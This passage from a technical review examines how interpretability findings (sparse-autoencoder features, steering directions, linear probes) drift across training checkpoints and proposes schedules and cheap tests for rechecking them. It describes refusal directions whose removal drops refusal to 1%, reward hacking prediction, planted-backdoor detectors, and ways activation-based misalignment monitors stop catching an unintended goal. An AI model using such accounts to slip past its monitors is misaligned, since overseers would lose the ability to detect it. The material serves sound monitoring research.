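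Fine-tuning seems to preserve feature directions but change what activates them. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders trained on six base models to the chat versions of those models. The unexplained share of the variation in activations rose by only 7–8%, and most of the rise came from the switch to chat text rather than the change of model. But on tokens where the two models' activations clearly differed, only 10–50% of the active features were the same. In Gemma-2-2B, of the 64 features that harmful requests activated most relative to harmless ones, only five were the same before and after fine-tuning. A dictionary can therefore still reconstruct a model's activations well when its feature labels are no longer accurate. Some dictionaries transfer less well. He and colleagues found that one fitted to the final readout of Pythia-160M failed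 on early checkpoints.

A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to encourage a behaviour, or remove from them to suppress it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, moved such directions from base models to their post-trained versions. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the base model's direction for true versus false statements worked almost as well as the post-trained models' own. Its direction for refusing harmful requests mostly did not:

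| Direction removed from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Its own | 1% |
| From an intermediate fine-tuned model | 36% |
| From the base model | 95% |

The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so it may have had little refusal mechanism to find. Yet adding the base model's direction to the intermediate model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Adding a direction can still induce a behaviour when removing it no longer prevents that behaviour, so a recheck should test both.

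The kind of fine-tuning matters too. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that training on chains of reasoning produced a distinct way of computing refusal in all three models studied. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors that improve mathematical performance transfer partially between related models. In five transfers between a base model and an instruction-tuned or mathematical variant, borrowed vectors gave 28–74% of the gain that a model got from its own vectors.

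### Linear probes

Probes can keep working after further training even when a model's representations rotate. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to a chat version of each model and a version fine-tuned on reasoning text from a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set.

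If rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only thing weakening a probe, the probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes. For the reasoning models this would be 82–86%, but the probes kept 88–98%. Only movement along a probe's weight vector changes its output, so part of the rotation may not have affected it. Tsatsos advises measuring transfer directly, since the angle predicted it poorly.

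The AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, but a monitor also needs a threshold. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful when the probes were applied to the base models, and 38–68% when they were applied to the reasoning models. A developer who checked only the AUC would have missed this rise in false alarms.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* states as a general rule that a probe or sparse autoencoder degrades when moved to another checkpoint. The rule has exceptions during pretraining as well. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe trained on Apertus-8B's checkpoint at step 400,000 still had an AUC of 0.74 at the final checkpoint, more than 2.2 million steps later. However, that probe predicts how well the model will do on test questions, and such a probe may carry over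 more easily than one for a specific concept.

A probe that still works also doesn't show that the model still uses the information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, probes were at or near their ceiling in every model, and post-training greatly improved several models' answers.

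### Three rules for rechecking

A researcher could recheck findings at stage boundaries identified by the LLC, at fixed intervals, or whenever a quick test of the finding fails. In the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the boundaries are at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, and training ends at step 50,000.

Suppose someone labels the model's attention heads at step 5,000 and repeats the work every 5,000 steps. The whole of stage LM3, from step 6,500 to 8,500, falls between the checks at 5,000 and 10,000. If a label no longer fits at step 10,000, the change could have happened in LM2, LM3 or LM4, and the check would miss any change that had already reversed.

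Checking only at the stage boundaries would provide checks before and after LM3 but leave the last 33,000 steps, two thirds of the run, unchecked until the end. Head 0:7 was still changing its role during those steps. Boundary checks would also miss the first connections of the induction circuit, which form early in LM2.

Change is usually fastest early in training, so it makes more sense to space checks by a constant ratio than at equal intervals. The LM3 stage ends at about 1.31 times the step number where it begins, so if each check comes at 1.3 times the step number of the previous one, at least one must fall inside the stage.

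| Schedule | Checks | Checks inside LM3 | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5,000 steps | 10 | None | 5,000 steps |
| Every 2,000 steps | 25 | Step 8,000 | 2,000 steps |
| At LLC boundaries and the end | 5 | Only at its two ends | 33,000 steps |
| Each 30% later than the last, from step 900, and the end | 17 | About step 7,300 | About 10,600 steps |

This ratio works because the length of LM3 is already known. In a new model, the researcher would have to guess the length of the shortest important change.

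The third rule avoids much of this guesswork, since a cheap test can run at every saved checkpoint and a full analysis is needed only after a failure. For features, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a suitable method: pass the activations of every checkpoint through one fixed sparse autoencoder, then compare how strongly and how often each feature is active. Other findings call for other tests:

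| Finding | Cheap test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron list | Rank the neurons again on two new sets of prompts | Whether the neurons still affect the output |
| Head or circuit | Score the heads again and remove them once | Other heads that now share the work |
| Feature | Apply the old dictionary to fixed text | New uses that the text doesn't cover |
| Steering direction | Add it and remove it on about 100 prompts | Side effects on other behaviour |
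| Probe | Apply the old weights and threshold to labelled examples | Whether the model uses the information |
| Algorithm | Repeat an intervention that rules out the alternatives | Changes on other kinds of input |

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If each of 17 tests has a 5% chance of failing by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm is 58%. Repeating every failed test on fresh examples reduces this to about 4%, provided the two samples are independent.

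When a test does fail, the next step is to find out whether the information has moved or disappeared. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer a useful distinction from their work on networks that forget one task while learning another. If training rotates a feature's vector $\phi_i$ but keeps it separate from the others, later layers may misread it, and adjusting the readout repairs the damage. If the vector moves towards those of other features, the feature loses capacity, which they define as

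$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

Two features of equal length at right angles each have a capacity of 1. At 60 degrees this falls to 0.8, and at 30 degrees to 0.57, and later layers cannot restore what is lost. When a probe fails, it is worth fitting a new one on the same layer. If the new probe works, the information has only moved. If it fails too, the information has faded, become mixed with something else, or taken a form that a linear probe can't detect.

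Nobody seems to have compared the three rules in an experiment. On present evidence, the best choice is to run a test that takes little compute at checks spaced by a constant ratio, and to add checks whenever developers change the data, the learning rate or the objective. Developers know in advance when they will make these changes, but not when stage boundaries will occur. It is also reasonable to check again at an LLC boundary if someone has already computed the curve, but for the small language model, computing it took far more compute than the training itself.

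### Recognizing a boundary in time

Another problem with rechecking at LLC boundaries is that, during a live run, a plateau can be recognized only from later checkpoints. The small language model's LLC rose by about 49 from the start of training to step 6,500, then fell by 1.57 over the 2,000 steps of LM3. If it fell evenly, then at step 7,000 it was only 0.4 below its peak, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Much of LM3 would have passed before the peak was obvious. Smoothing makes this worse because it uses estimates from both sides of a point, and the newest checkpoint has neighbours on only one side.

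This delay hardly matters for research on saved checkpoints, because researchers can go back and check the right ones. A warning during training would require a prediction, and such predictions are lacking for other measures as well as the LLC. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence for early warnings from inside networks is retrospective: researchers analyse the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints.

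Some results are close to counterexamples. Aoyama and colleagues' formula can be used to predict when induction heads will form before training starts, but it doesn't use the LLC. Chen and colleagues predicted a transition in their toy model, but for a Bayesian posterior rather than a training run. Wang and Murfet predicted which of two bracket-checking algorithms their models would favour, but not when it would appear.

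Stecher and colleagues used features' activity at step 1,000 to predict which would be long-lasting. Their predictor ranked a long-lasting feature above one that was not in about four of five pairs. But they fitted it using labels from the finished run. A real forecast would use a predictor fitted on one run to identify the long-lasting features of another run before that second run finished.

The review also describes successful forecasts that don't rely on internal stages. Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would be able to do it. Another group used measurements from training, such as the diversity of the model's outputs, to predict reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what users want. Their predictions had an AUC of 0.82. These cases show that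 some changes are predictable, but not that the LLC can predict them.

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should ask why a model *developed* a behaviour, since an answer would apply to every model from the same training process. They would count prediction as the first sign of progress, followed by intervening when training goes wrong and designing training that reliably produces the desired properties. They add that a predictor fitted to past runs may explain nothing. Even such a predictor would help researchers decide when to recheck a finding, but the LLC has not yet provided one.

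### Monitors built on one checkpoint

Suppose a developer finds a feature that is active when a model pursues an unintended goal, and uses it to trigger an alarm. Further training could rotate the feature so that the alarm misses it, or make it respond to harmless text. The alarm's scores could also shift relative to the threshold, as they did for Tsatsos's probes. Or the model could pursue the same goal through other features while the monitored one stayed inactive.

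A quick test could catch these failures, but it would need examples in which the goal is known to be active, and developers may not have any. They could plant a known behaviour in a copy of the current checkpoint and check whether the detector flags it. According to Tsatsos, the detectors that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built for models with planted backdoors worked across different hidden goals when the models shared a base model, but not across base models. This suggests that the copy should come from the same training run. Even then, a planted goal may differ internally from one that arises on its own.

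*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor designed for a changing model. It takes the directions of seven traits from the base model, keeps them fixed, and measures how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts has moved along them at each fine-tuning checkpoint. A regression then uses these shifts to estimate how misaligned the model has become. The regression must be fitted separately for each model, using checkpoints whose misalignment is already known, so this method also depends on having examples of the failure.

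Researchers have not shown that the LLC can reveal when a monitor stops working. A change in its curve might justify an extra test, but a flat curve is no reason to skip one, because parts of a network can swap roles without changing the LLC.
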